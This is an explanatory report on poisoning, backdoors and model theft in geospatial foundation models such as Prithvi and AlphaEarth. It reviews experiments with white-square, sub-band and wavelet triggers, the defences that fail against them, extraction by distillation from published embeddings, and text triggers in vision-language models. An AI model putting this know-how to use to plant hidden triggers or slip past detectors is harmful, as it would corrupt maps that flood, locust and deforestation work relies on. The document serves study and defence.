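# Security of geospatial foundation models against poisoning and model theft

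## How geospatial foundation models are built, shared and attacked

A geospatial foundation model is a large neural network trained on satellite images or other location data. Users then adapt it to many mapping tasks, such as outlining a flood, telling maize from soybeans or finding new buildings. Two well-known examples are Prithvi, which IBM and NASA give away, and AlphaEarth Foundations, which Google DeepMind keeps on its own servers. These models are useful because satellites produce far more images than people can label, and a network that already captures the general look of the Earth's surface needs fewer labelled examples to learn each task.

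*The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2025) describes the result as a "separation of duties" in which large providers carry out the costly first stage of training and experts in forestry, farming or disaster relief adapt the model. The split creates two security problems. Someone may tamper with a model so that it misbehaves, and the forestry agency that builds on it has not seen its training data. Someone may also copy a model without permission, and the provider may never find out.

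### From satellite archive to finished map

Geospatial foundation models are trained on archives of satellite images. Each image is made of several layers called bands, and each band records one range of wavelengths. Red light is one band, and infrared light fills several more. In *Prithvi-EO-2.0*, Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues (2024) trained the second version of Prithvi on a NASA archive that merges images from the American Landsat and European Sentinel-2 satellites at 30 metres per pixel. They kept the six bands that both record.

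An archive tile measures about 110 kilometres on a side, too large for a network to process at once, so engineers cut tiles into small squares called chips. Szwarcman and colleagues chose 3,028 training tiles to cover the world's land types and ecological regions, and cut them into chips of 256 by 256 pixels. Each sample stacks four images of one place, taken one to six months apart. The team discarded samples with more than 20% cloud or more than 1% missing pixels, which left 4.2 million samples. These filters catch clouds and sensor faults, but a clear image that someone had altered on purpose would probably pass them.

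The next step is pre-training, the costly first stage of training, which usually needs no labels. In Prithvi's version, the software hides most of an image and the network predicts the missing part. According to IBM and NASA's *Prithvi-EO-2.0-300M-TL / config.json*, the settings file for the smaller of two model sizes, the software divides a crop of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16, which makes 196 patches per date and 784 over the four dates. It hides 75% of them at random. The remaining 196 go into the encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises an image, a pixel or a place. In Prithvi, each patch covers a square of ground 480 metres on a side and gets a list of 1,024 numbers.

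A second network, the decoder, takes those lists and predicts the pixels of the 588 hidden patches. The training program measures the average squared difference between predicted and true pixels and adjusts the weights (the millions of internal numbers that determine what a network does) to reduce it. It goes through the whole dataset 400 times. Copying colours from neighbouring patches reduces the error only partly. Predicting how a field looks in August from an image of it in May also requires patterns in how crops grow, which the encoder's weights come to store.

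*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) combines two training methods, reconstructing hidden images and matching two views of the same place. Brown and colleagues trained a model with about 480 million weights on more than 3 billion image frames, in 8.4 million sequences from 5.1 million sites. The model takes in optical and radar images and is trained to reconstruct frames held back from the input, along with other measurements of the same place such as elevation, climate and laser readings of tree height. Brown and colleagues also aligned the embeddings with text, using Wikipedia articles tied to coordinates and records of species sightings.

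For the matching part, the program runs the network twice on the same place and period. One run, which Brown and colleagues call the teacher, receives all the images. The other, the student, receives a thinned set, perhaps with the radar removed or half the year missing. Each run produces an embedding of 64 numbers, scaled to length 1 so it is a point on a sphere. If μ is the teacher's embedding and μₛ the student's, the penalty is (1 − μ·μₛ)/2, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Reducing this penalty makes the embedding depend less on which satellite happened to pass on a cloudless day. Tessera, an open model from the University of Cambridge, also learns by comparing several cloud-free images of a scene across the year, and it produces 128 numbers for every 10-metre square, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Cambridge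 AI tool converts satellite archives into accessible Earth intelligence*.

AlphaEarth produces one embedding per 10-metre pixel per year. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025) reports more than 1.4 trillion embeddings per year. At 64 bytes each, a year's embeddings take up roughly 90 terabytes. Google offers the embeddings for 2017 to 2024 for download, produced by a slightly later version of the model that was trained on over 10.1 million sequences.

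The last step is fine-tuning, which is further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller labelled dataset for one task. To map floods, Szwarcman and colleagues attached a new decoder to Prithvi's encoder and used a dataset of 446 images with every pixel labelled as land or water. One graphics processor (GPU) was enough for this, whereas pre-training the encoder had used 80 GPUs for a total of about 21,000 GPU-hours. AlphaEarth leaves users even less work because its embeddings are already computed. Brown and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to them, using at most 300 labelled examples per class.

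The gain is largest where labels are scarce. NASA describes a test in which researchers mapped mangroves and shrimp ponds with 6,540 labelled chips, then with progressively fewer, down to 327. With all the chips, a conventional network trained from scratch mapped mangroves slightly better than Prithvi's 300-million-parameter version, with 84% overlap with the true area against 82%. With 327 chips, the conventional network fell to 73%, while Prithvi still reached 79%. So users with little labelled data have the strongest reason to download someone else's model, but they also have little data to test it with.

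### What an outsider can reach

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can also add a backdoor to a finished model by training it further. Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its outputs, without its weights. Attackers usually do this by distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). AlphaEarth's internal teacher and student share one set of weights, so that setup does not copy a model.

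Which attacks are open to an outsider depends on what the makers and users of a model expose.

| What the outsider can reach | Example | Attack it permits | Who could mount it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Labelled flood chips; web text tied to places | Poisoning, including backdoors | A contributor, labeller or host of a dataset; for a space agency's archive, only an insider or an intruder |
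| Downloadable weights | Prithvi | Planting a backdoor and passing on the altered copy; reuse against the owner's terms | Anyone with a GPU and some skill, if a victim picks up the altered copy |
| Published embeddings | AlphaEarth's yearly layers | Extraction by distillation | Anyone who can download the layers and matching satellite images and pay for the training |
| Query service | Embeddings or maps on request | Extraction from collected answers; where the service accepts users' own images, trial-and-error search for inputs that fool it | A customer with a large enough allowance of queries |

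Large training sets are much harder to poison than small ones. Poisoning one per cent of Prithvi's pre-training set would mean getting 42,000 samples into the model through a government archive, while one per cent of the flood dataset is only four or five images. Text is easier to influence than satellite imagery because anyone can edit Wikipedia, but Brown and colleagues treat text as an auxiliary task, so it may have little effect on the embeddings. A user who wants to rule out poisoning needs provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to it. For the small labelled datasets that people share for fine-tuning, that record is often the only way to tell whether the data has been doctored.

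Nobody can find a backdoor in downloaded weights by reading through 300 million numbers. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, IBM and NASA's page *Prithvi-EO-2.0-300M-TL* offers the weights as a single 1.33-gigabyte file in Python's pickle format, which can contain program code as well as numbers. The site marks the file "Safe", but the scan behind that label looks for malicious code and gives no assurance about how the weights behave. *Threat modelling geospatial machine learning systems*, a 2021 analysis by the security company F-Secure, notes that pre-trained models are hard to check for defects and that a fine-tuned model can inherit their weaknesses, so the attacker's main task is to get the victim to use the wrong file. The protections available against theft of the weights are licence terms and watermarks, which are hidden marks that let an owner later identify a model or dataset.

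Published embeddings are unusually useful for copying a model. Google has released AlphaEarth's embeddings but not its weights. Most of the images used to produce those embeddings are also public, so anyone can pair the two and train a student model to imitate AlphaEarth, as the BetaEarth project has done. A query service provides the same kind of pairs in smaller amounts. In July 2026, Google Maps Platform announced a private preview of a service that generates embeddings on demand. According to Google, customers choose the region and dates and Google supplies the imagery, so an attacker could collect embeddings but would have little opportunity to submit a doctored image.

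A model can be open on several of these routes at once. The research institute Ai2 released *OlmoEarth v1.3* in October 2026 with its weights, code and precomputed embeddings. An attacker has no reason to extract such a model, because the original is free to download, but can easily make an altered copy.

### Poisoning and adversarial examples

Poisoning is easy to confuse with a better-studied attack, the adversarial example, which is an input altered so that an already trained, unpoisoned model gets it wrong. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) defines it for a classifier *f* and an image *x* whose correct label is *y*. The attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than a set limit ε, such that *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*. If ε is small enough, people can't see the difference. The review shows an image of an aeroplane that a classifier labels "runway" after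 such a change, and an image with many narrow bands on which a classifier's accuracy falls to 35%. These classifiers are all task-specific and much smaller than Prithvi.

Xu and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has the model's structure, weights and training data, and black-box when the attacker sees only its outputs. Anyone who downloads Prithvi has its structure and weights. An organisation that fine-tunes the model in private keeps its own decoder and labels private, so an attacker targeting that organisation has a level of knowledge between these two cases.

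Poisoning changes the model until someone retrains or repairs it, while an adversarial example leaves the model unchanged. A backdoor requires both tampering before or during training and a trigger in the image at the time of use. Clean training data prevents data poisoning but not adversarial examples, which also work on models that were never tampered with.

F-Secure describes how one altered image can either poison a model during training or deceive a finished one. Most pipelines shrink large images before a network processes them, so an attacker can prepare a photograph of a full car park that looks half empty once shrunk. If the image enters the training set, it poisons the model, because a person labels the full-size version and the network trains on the shrunken one, for which the label is wrong. If the same image reaches a finished car-counting model, the model miscounts that car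 park but is otherwise unaffected. F-Secure suggests comparing the shrunken image with the original, which works in both cases.

The two attacks also call for different measurements. The main measure for a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. This rate means little without the model's accuracy on ordinary images, which a good backdoor leaves almost unchanged because routine testing would reveal a drop.

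Poisoning a model and copying it can each make the other easier. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of foundation models in general, notes that a faithful copy can replace the original in further attacks. An attacker can use it to design adversarial inputs or recover training data. So even a provider that cares only about accuracy, not commercial secrecy, has some reason to care about extraction.

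### Warnings for each stage of a model's life

*Building Privacy-Preserving and Secure Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models* (Rao, Gao, Mai and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad account of these risks for geospatial models. It is a vision paper that sets out a research programme and contains no experiments. Its scope is wider than models like Prithvi or AlphaEarth and includes chatbots that answer questions about places and models that combine text with street photographs.

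For pre-training, Rao and colleagues worry about privacy. A model might memorise home addresses, or link a building to residents who mentioned it on social media, and then answer a stranger who uploads a photograph and asks who lives there. They discuss poisoning at the fine-tuning stage, where malicious entries in the instruction data, the written requests and model answers that teach a chatbot to follow instructions, could plant a backdoor that makes the model reveal where individuals live. They do not discuss poisoned pre-training images.

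Once the model is in service, users' requests collect on a central server, where they may leak. Rao and colleagues devote one sentence to weight theft at this stage, saying that an intruder on the server might steal the weights and reconstruct training data from them. A model connected to outside databases might reveal their credentials, and crafted prompts could extract memorised data or the operator's hidden instructions. The last stage is feedback, the ratings that developers use to improve a chatbot. Attackers could submit misleading ratings in bulk or corrupt the reward signal, which might lead the model to state false geography or take sides in territorial disputes. To counter these attacks, Rao and colleagues suggest testing each version on a fixed set of geographic questions, monitoring the distribution of feedback and saving weights regularly so that developers can restore an earlier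 version.

Much of this does not carry over to models that only make maps or embeddings. Prithvi and AlphaEarth take no written instructions and learn from no user ratings, so neither of the poisoning routes in the paper applies to them. The closest equivalents are tampering with labelled chips and altering weights. Rao and colleagues leave out both, along with copying a model through its outputs. Their list is a better fit for the assistants that companies now build on top of geospatial models.

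### Possible harms and the evidence for them

There is little direct evidence on the security of geospatial foundation models. F-Secure's analysis uses a hypothetical car-counting system and reports no real-world attack. In 2022, Xu and colleagues called research on AI security in remote sensing "still in its infancy". In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) still describe targeted adversarial attacks on models that interpret satellite images in words as largely unexplored. They attacked several such models, including some built for satellite images, but they altered only the inputs and not the training. Most measured results on poisoning come from smaller satellite-image classifiers or general image encoders, so their relevance to a model like Prithvi has to be inferred.

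NASA's *Planet in a Program* (2026) describes a group that adapted an early version of Prithvi to predict locust breeding grounds in several regions of Africa. If such a group had started from an altered copy that left certain breeding grounds off the map, control teams would have gone elsewhere and the swarms could have reached crops. NASA and IBM learned of the project from an unexpected e-mail. Because anyone can download the weights, the developers have no list of users to warn when an altered copy is found.

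A copied model mainly hurts the business of whoever paid for the original. Google's on-demand embeddings can cover periods as short as five days, and Techlusive's *Google launches Custom Satellite Embeddings powered by AlphaEarth Foundations* (2026) lists crop-damage estimates, farm finance and compliance with European deforestation rules among the intended uses. A rival that trained a student model on the free yearly embeddings might sell a similar service without building the original, whose training data alone take up about 6 pebibytes (some 6,700 terabytes). Buyers would also be at risk, because a student reproduces its teacher imperfectly. An importer who relies on the copy to show that a plantation replaced no forest may not know where the two models disagree.

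## Hidden triggers in labelled satellite images

The simplest way to plant a backdoor through a labelled fine-tuning dataset is to stamp a small mark on some images and change their labels to one the attacker chooses. A network trained on this dataset learns the real classes from the untouched images, but it also learns to assign the attacker's label to images with the mark. Ordinary test images don't contain the mark, so test scores stay high.

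This method is called BadNets, after a 2017 demonstration on photographs. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes its usual form, in which the attacker puts the same square of pixels at the same position in every poisoned image. The survey also describes blended triggers, in which a faint second picture (Hello Kitty, in one example) covers the whole image. Researchers have tried both designs on satellite and aerial images, but they targeted ordinary single-task networks, not geospatial foundation models. The results therefore apply most directly to fine-tuning, where users also train on labelled images.

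### The first satellite experiment

*Susceptibility & defense of satellite image-trained convolutional networks to backdoor attacks* (Brewer, Lin and Runfola, 2022) was the first study to test a backdoor on networks trained with satellite images. It is part of geoLab's *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)*, which began in 2019 at William & Mary, an American university. The researchers added a 25-by-25-pixel white square to a corner of some images, changed those images' labels and trained VGG-16, a standard photo-recognition network. They used two datasets. UC Merced has 2,100 aerial images in 21 classes, such as golf course and harbour, and the other dataset pairs satellite images with ratings of road quality.

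Brewer's *Deep Learning From Space* describes collecting road data with a purpose-built Android app, because much of the world has no accurate record of its roads. A hidden error in a road-quality model would be hard to catch in such places, since officials may have no other survey to check the model against.

Xu and colleagues report in their review that the poisoned networks classified ordinary images normally but got the marked ones wrong. The mark is a square that is easy to see. At UC Merced's resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, it is 7.5 metres across on the ground and covers almost 1% of the image.

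Brewer, Lin and Runfola also tried to find the poisoned images with a defence called Activation Clustering. For each image in a class, the software records the activity of the network's last fully connected layer and condenses it to three numbers, then sorts the images into two groups. The split is more or less arbitrary in a clean class, but in a poisoned class the marked images may form their own group because the network arrives at their label differently. Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery* that neither this defence nor Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model, always worked in Brewer's tests.

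### A white square in every band

Islam and colleagues repeated the attack on images with many more bands. Their main dataset was EuroSAT, which has about 27,000 images from the Sentinel-2 satellites in ten classes, including annual crops, highways and rivers. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and has 13 bands, with wavelengths from 443 to 2,190 nanometres. The sharpest bands have a resolution of 10 metres per pixel, so an image covers a square of land 640 metres on a side.

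The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. For each band *i*, Islam and colleagues computed the altered image as

x′(i) = (1 − m) · x(i) + m · Δ, for i = 1, …, 13

where x(i) is the original band, Δ is the trigger pattern and m is a mask, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the image. Where the mask is 0, the pixel keeps its value, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. The pattern here was simply the value 1, the brightest possible. A dark forest pixel under the square therefore became white in all 13 bands, including the infrared ones that people cannot see.

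Islam and colleagues altered 10% of the training images in each class and labelled them all "River". They varied the square from 2 by 2 pixels (0.1% of the image) to 10 by 10 (2.4%). On clean images, a simple network with four convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) had an accuracy of 93% without the backdoor and 91% to 93% with it. ResNet-56, a deeper network, scored 96% without the backdoor and 96% to 97% with it. The attack success rate was 100% in both networks at every square size.

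The attack also succeeded every time on three other datasets. Two contain aerial images with four bands, and the third, So2Sat, contains satellite images with ten bands. On So2Sat, the clean network classified only 62% of images correctly, yet the poisoned network responded to every trigger. An unchanging bright square is much easier to learn than the difference between, say, sparse housing and scattered trees.

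These tests kept the trigger in the same corner and at the same brightness as in training. In practice, software often crops, resamples or rescales satellite images before a model processes them. A 2-by-2-pixel square on EuroSAT is 20 metres wide, so converting the image to Prithvi's 30-metre pixels would blend the square into its surroundings. A 10-by-10 square would still cover roughly 3 by 3 pixels, but nobody has measured whether that is enough to work as a trigger in a model built on Prithvi.

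### How eight defences performed

Islam and colleagues then ran eight published defences against their backdoored networks. Five of them try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, the best known, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign images of every other class to it. In symbols, it minimises

ℓ(yₜ, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m|₁

over the mask m and the pattern Δ. The first term is the network's error when the aim is to get class yₜ from the patched image A(x, m, Δ), and the second is a penalty on the size of the mask. In a clean network, turning a forest into a river requires repainting much of the picture. In a backdoored one, a small patch is enough for the attacker's chosen class. Neural Cleanse raises an alarm if one class needs an abnormally small patch, which it judges by an anomaly index with a threshold of 2.

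TABOR works the same way but adds penalties for scattered or oversized patches. Pixel Backdoor searches for changes to individual pixels without a mask. GangSweep and DeepInspect train a second network to generate the trigger, and neither needs the original training data.

Of the remaining defences, Activation Clustering sorts the training images, as in Brewer's experiment. Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that contribute least to ordinary classification, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them, and then retrains the network a little. STRIP runs while the model is in use, distorting each incoming image in several ways and checking whether the prediction changes. Predictions for a clean image usually vary, whereas a triggered image keeps getting the attacker's label.

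The table gives the number of trigger sizes at which each defence succeeded on the simple four-layer network. The last two columns cover a variant in which Islam and colleagues put the square in only some of the bands.

| Defence | Trigger in all 13 bands | Trigger in six "important" bands | Trigger in seven "less important" bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 1 of 8 (sizes 2 to 9) | Missed the one example shown | No detection result |
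| TABOR | 2 of 9, flagging several classes each time | No detection result | No detection result |
| DeepInspect | 2 of 9 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Pixel Backdoor | 1 of 9 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GangSweep | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Activation Clustering | 1 of 9 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fine-Pruning | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| STRIP | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

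Most defences usually missed even the plain white square. Detection also depended on the network. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor at five of nine sizes in EfficientNet, another standard network, but missed every size from 2 to 9 in ResNet-56. On Sat-4, one of the aerial datasets, it succeeded at six of nine sizes with ResNet-20 and at two of nine with the simple network. The absence of an alarm from Neural Cleanse is therefore very weak evidence that a network has no backdoor.

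The counts are too small to rank the defences finely. Islam and colleagues give only one result per trigger size, and the results vary erratically. With a square trigger in all bands, STRIP let through none of the triggered images at 7 by 7, 3.5% at 8 by 8, 44.7% at 9 by 9 and none at 10 by 10. Its successes fell from six to three when the trigger moved to the important bands, but a gap of that size would appear in about a third of such comparisons even if the two attacks were equally easy to detect.

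### Triggers confined to a few bands

To choose the bands, Islam and colleagues used Score-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that a network's answer depends on. They fed a clean network one band at a time, with the other twelve set to zero, and measured how strongly it responded to the River class. Six bands passed their threshold: red, green, blue, cirrus, and two of the four "red edge" bands just beyond visible red. They called the other seven less important.

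The ranking is a little odd. Satellites carry the cirrus band to detect thin high cloud, and it shows almost nothing of the ground. The near-infrared band is useful for finding rivers because water looks very dark in it, yet it ranked in the less important group. The ranking probably reflects how this network reacts to an image that is mostly zeros, and another network might produce a different list.

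The same masking formula applies, but only to the chosen bands. This restriction barely weakened the attack. With the trigger in the important bands, accuracy on clean images was 92% to 93%, and the success rate was 99% for the smallest square and 100% for all the others. With the trigger in the less important bands, the success rate was 100% for every square size.

The attacks differed most clearly when Islam and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor. They assumed that the victim knew which class the attacker had chosen. They then stamped the reconstructed trigger on clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the network for another 50 passes through the data, so that it would stop associating the trigger with rivers. The attack success rates afterwards, averaged over the nine sizes, were:

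| Bands with the trigger | After removal with Neural Cleanse | After removal with TABOR |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 36% | 52% |
| Seven "less important" | 24% | 21% |
| Six "important" | 84% | 88% |

A success rate near 10% means that the backdoor is practically gone, since about one in ten EuroSAT images shows a river anyway. Removal brought the rate down to about that level for several of the larger squares in all bands. In the important bands, it did so only for the smallest square, and the trigger still succeeded more than 90% of the time for most sizes above 3 by 3.

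According to Islam and colleagues, this happens because Neural Cleanse and TABOR were designed for photographs, where a sticker or a white patch changes red, green and blue together. Both defences therefore search with a single mask shared by all 13 bands, so marking a pixel overwrites it in every band. The real trigger overwrites six bands and leaves the landscape visible in the other seven, which a shared mask cannot reproduce. The search can only find some other patch that has the same effect, usually a bigger one. In an example with a 9-by-9 square, the patch that Neural Cleanse found was about as large as the one it found for a clean network, so the anomaly index stayed below 2 and the defence raised no alarm.

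This explanation fits the important bands but not the seven less important ones. A trigger in those seven also breaks the assumption of a shared mask, yet it was easier to remove than a trigger in all 13 bands. The choice of bands therefore seems to matter as well as the number, perhaps because a trigger in bands the network already relies on is harder to separate from its normal behaviour. Islam and colleagues did not test Neural Cleanse with a separate mask for each band. That would be the obvious fix, and it would show how much of the problem comes from the shared mask.

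They also write in their abstract that no method could defend against the sub-band attack, but their results don't fully support this. STRIP caught the trigger at three of nine sizes in the important bands, and they report no sub-band results for three of the eight defences.

For someone inspecting a dataset by eye, however, the square is easier to find in the important bands, because these include red, green and blue, which any normal colour preview shows. A reviewer who looked only at colour pictures would miss a square in the less important bands. Viewing each band as a separate greyscale image would reveal the square in either case, and a simple program could search for blocks of pixels that all have the maximum value.

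### Who could carry out the attack

Islam and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls training, including the data, the settings and the weights. They justify this with a scenario in which a small company or local government lacks the computing power to train a network and hires a contractor. The client tests the finished model on labelled images it kept back, and rejects the model if it performs badly. A dishonest contractor can pass this test because the backdoored model is as accurate as a clean one.

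The scenario is realistic enough, and it answers the objection that 10% is a lot of data to poison, because the contractor never has to show anyone the altered images. But the perfect success rate is less impressive if the contractor controls every step of training, since poisoning a tenth of the data is then one of the cruder of many ways to make the model misbehave.

The objection is stronger if the attacker can only publish a dataset and hope that others use it. EuroSAT has between 2,000 and 3,000 images per class. Relabelling a tenth of the images in the other nine classes as rivers adds about 2,400 false rivers, roughly as many as there are real ones. If a user opened 20 random images from the River folder, about ten would show fields, factories or houses. Islam and colleagues accept that passing poisoned datasets to victims is hard in practice, and they did not test a share smaller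 than a tenth. The amount of poison an attacker needs is better documented for general image encoders, including those trained without labels.

The outsourcing scenario also limits which defences the client could use. Activation Clustering needs the poisoned training images, which the contractor would keep or replace with clean ones. STRIP works only once a triggered image arrives. Neural Cleanse, TABOR, Pixel Backdoor and Fine-Pruning can run on the client's own clean images, and GangSweep and DeepInspect need no training data, but these defences failed most often in the tests.

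The scenario also leaves open how the trigger gets into the image when the client uses the model. Sentinel-2 images come from the European Space Agency, not from the contractor, so someone would have to alter the files on their way to the model or build the trigger on the ground. Bright roofing sheets could perhaps imitate a white square in visible light. But the sub-band trigger must be bright in red light at 665 nanometres and again at 740, while leaving the band between them, at 705, unchanged. It must also appear in the cirrus band, which barely registers the ground. No ordinary material would do this, so the sub-band attack is realistic only for someone who can edit image files.

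A contractor who also supplied the software that prepares images could use it to add the square. But a contractor with that much access might find it simpler to falsify the finished map. The backdoor would mainly help an attacker who expects the client to inspect the software and the maps but not the model's weights.

Users of geospatial foundation models are often in a similar position to the client, even if they have never hired a contractor. Someone who downloads a crop classifier that a stranger fine-tuned from Prithvi has the finished model and some test images of their own, but can't see how the model was trained. A trigger designed for all six of Islam's important bands would lose half of them in such a model, because Prithvi's six input bands include only red, green and blue from that set.

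### A trigger blended into the coarse part of the image

In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) tried to make a trigger that people would not notice by spreading it thinly over the whole image and leaving the fine detail unchanged.

A wavelet transform separates an image into a coarse version and the details needed to restore the original. In the simplest kind, the software takes two neighbouring pixels, say 100 and 104, and stores their average, 102, and half their difference, 2. The original values are then 102 − 2 and 102 + 2. Doing this along rows and columns produces a half-size image of averages and three sets of differences, which hold the horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The averages are the low-frequency part of the image, meaning broad patches of colour and brightness, and the differences are the high-frequency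 part, such as roof edges and road markings. The software can split the averages again to get a coarser version.

Dräger and colleagues used a somewhat smoother wavelet and split each image twice, so each number in the coarse version summarised a block of about four pixels by four. They did the same to a trigger image and mixed the two coarse versions:

x′ₐ = (1 − α) · xₐ + α · tₐ

Here xₐ is the coarse version of the original image, tₐ is the coarse version of the trigger image, and α is the strength of the mixture, set to 0.4. They then rebuilt the picture from the mixed coarse version and the original's details. Houses and roads keep their sharp outlines, but the colours shift slightly. The trigger image was either the average of ten pictures from ten classes or ten strips from such pictures stitched together.

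The attack poisoned 30% of the training images. It moved each label up by one rather than changing them all to a single target such as River, so class 3 became class 4 and the last class became the first. For mapping, where a network labels every pixel separately, it shifted each pixel's label in the same way.

The table shows the averaged trigger's range of results across four networks for each task. For comparison, it includes the white square from Brewer's experiment, which Dräger and colleagues tested under the same conditions. The mapping scores are mean F1 scores, which combine missed pixels and false detections into one figure.

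| Dataset and task | Score of clean networks | Score after wavelet poisoning | Success of wavelet trigger | Success of white square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced, scenes | 90–98% | 84–94% | 67–85% | 45–86% |
| AID, scenes | 89–95% | 86–95% | 93–96% | 94–100% |
| Vaihingen, mapping | 82–83% | 75–82% | 85–86% | 16–42% |
| Zurich Summer, mapping | 77–78% | 75–77% | 87–90% | 9–31% |

In whole-scene classification, the wavelet trigger had no consistent advantage over the white square, which did slightly better on AID, a set of 10,000 Google Earth images. Both triggers were weaker on UC Merced, probably because its training set has only 1,050 images and the networks had to learn a separate false label for each of 21 classes. The stitched trigger raised the wavelet attack's success on UC Merced to between 88% and 92%, but it left faint horizontal lines in the images.

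The difference was much larger for mapping. A network that labels each pixel relies mostly on the area around it, so a square in the corner has little influence on how the network labels a house at the other end of the image. The wavelet trigger covers the whole image. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) likewise describes pixel-by-pixel labelling as a harder target and reports low success rates for early attacks on it. Most mapping applications of geospatial foundation models, including flood and burn scar mapping, label pixels this way, so the EuroSAT results probably overstate the danger that a small square poses to them.

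The success rates are hard to interpret because Dräger and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, whether or not it was the shifted label. The white square's 16% success rate on Vaihingen may therefore be little more than a clean network's ordinary error rate. The same problem affects the wavelet figures, because mixing 40% of another picture into the coarse part of an image could confuse even a network with no backdoor. Dräger and colleagues do not report how clean networks perform on the altered images.

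Training on the poisoned images does seem to have had an effect. Success generally rose with the share of poisoned images, and in the example maps of Zurich the model labelled water as railway, the next class on the list. But because the comparison is missing, nobody can tell how much of the 85% to 90% comes from the backdoor and how much from the distortion.

The wavelet step makes the trigger harder to notice but barely affects how often the attack succeeds. When Dräger and colleagues mixed the images directly, without the transform, the mixed images looked blurred, but the averaged trigger still fooled one network on UC Merced 71% of the time, compared with 73% with the transform. With the stitched trigger, direct mixing succeeded slightly more often than the wavelet version.

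Dräger and colleagues judged visibility from example pictures and did not ask people to pick out the altered ones. Xu and colleagues, whose review shares two authors with the wavelet study, concede that existing triggers either are visible squares or cause differences in visual style. A slight change of colour would be hard to notice in a single satellite image, since haze, season and the angle of the sun have similar effects, but it would be easier to find by comparing the image with the original from the satellite archive. Dräger and colleagues tested no defences. Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to detecting a trigger that covers the whole image, because it penalises large masks.

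A 30% share would mean altering about 134 of the 446 images in the flood dataset that Szwarcman and colleagues used for Prithvi. Moving each label up by one would also be useless to most attackers on this dataset, because it has only two classes, so the change would swap land and water and produce an obviously inverted map. An attacker who wanted to hide a flood would need a trigger that turns water into land and leaves everything else unchanged. Dräger and colleagues did not try such a targeted trigger.

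### Later attacks on detectors and image-reading chatbots

Later work has mostly looked for triggers that suit satellite images better. *Stealth Backdoor Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) replaces the white square with marks that blend into the terrain. It also adds small adversarial changes to the poisoned images to make the backdoor more effective.

In *OOBA*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked drone object detectors, which draw a box around each aircraft, vehicle or building they find. They poisoned the training data with slightly misplaced boxes, so the backdoored detector reports an object in the wrong place when the trigger is present. A second version of the attack changes the object's class. According to Huang and colleagues, the shifted boxes include extra background, which helps the detector learn the backdoor even for tiny objects. Position errors would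 matter for counting or tracking vehicles, and a test that checks only the objects' classes would miss them.

Researchers have also applied the idea of placing a trigger in selected layers to models that combine sensors. *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* describes an attack on networks that label pixels using a colour image and a thermal image. The attacker puts the trigger on a single object and relabels only that object's pixels, so the rest of the map stays correct. This would suit someone hiding one building better than Dräger's attack, which corrupts the entire map. Geospatial foundation models such as AlphaEarth also combine sensors.

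Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, are the largest models in this line of research. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested twelve attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. The images were everyday photographs, not satellite data, and about 1% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. One of the attacker's goals, called perceptual hijack, was to make the model describe a picture of the attacker's choice instead of the one it was given. A small patch used as the trigger succeeded in 0.6% of cases with LLaVA and 3% with Qwen, while a trigger blended over the whole image succeeded in 94% and 72%.

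The small square trigger that always worked on EuroSAT hardly worked in this benchmark. The lower share of poisoned data, the larger models and the more complicated task may all have contributed, and the benchmark does not separate their effects. The result is a good reason not to assume that Islam's 100% success rate carries over to a large pre-trained model. Blended triggers look like the more serious threat to such models, as they do for mapping.

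An attacker who controls the training can also plant a backdoor without the model's original training data. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents VLOOD, an attack that does this with unrelated images and uses a separate training objective to preserve the model's normal behaviour. Someone who wanted to pass on an altered copy of an open satellite chatbot would therefore not need the developer's dataset. This work, too, is not specific to satellite images.

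Written triggers were the most reliable in *BackdoorVLM*. A chosen word or phrase in the question produced the perceptual hijack in at least 97% of cases in both models, and when an attack combined a written trigger with a visual one, the written trigger usually had the stronger effect. In a satellite assistant, the trigger could be a place name in the user's question, and inspecting the imagery would not reveal it.

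## Backdoors in pre-trained image encoders

An attacker who controls the labels can create a backdoor by stamping a trigger, such as a square, on labelled images. Pre-training usually has no labels, but an attacker can still make the encoder give every image with the trigger an embedding close to a chosen one, such as that of a dry field. Images without the trigger keep their usual embeddings. Any classifier or mapping model that uses this encoder inherits the backdoor, even if its owner trains it only on correct labels.

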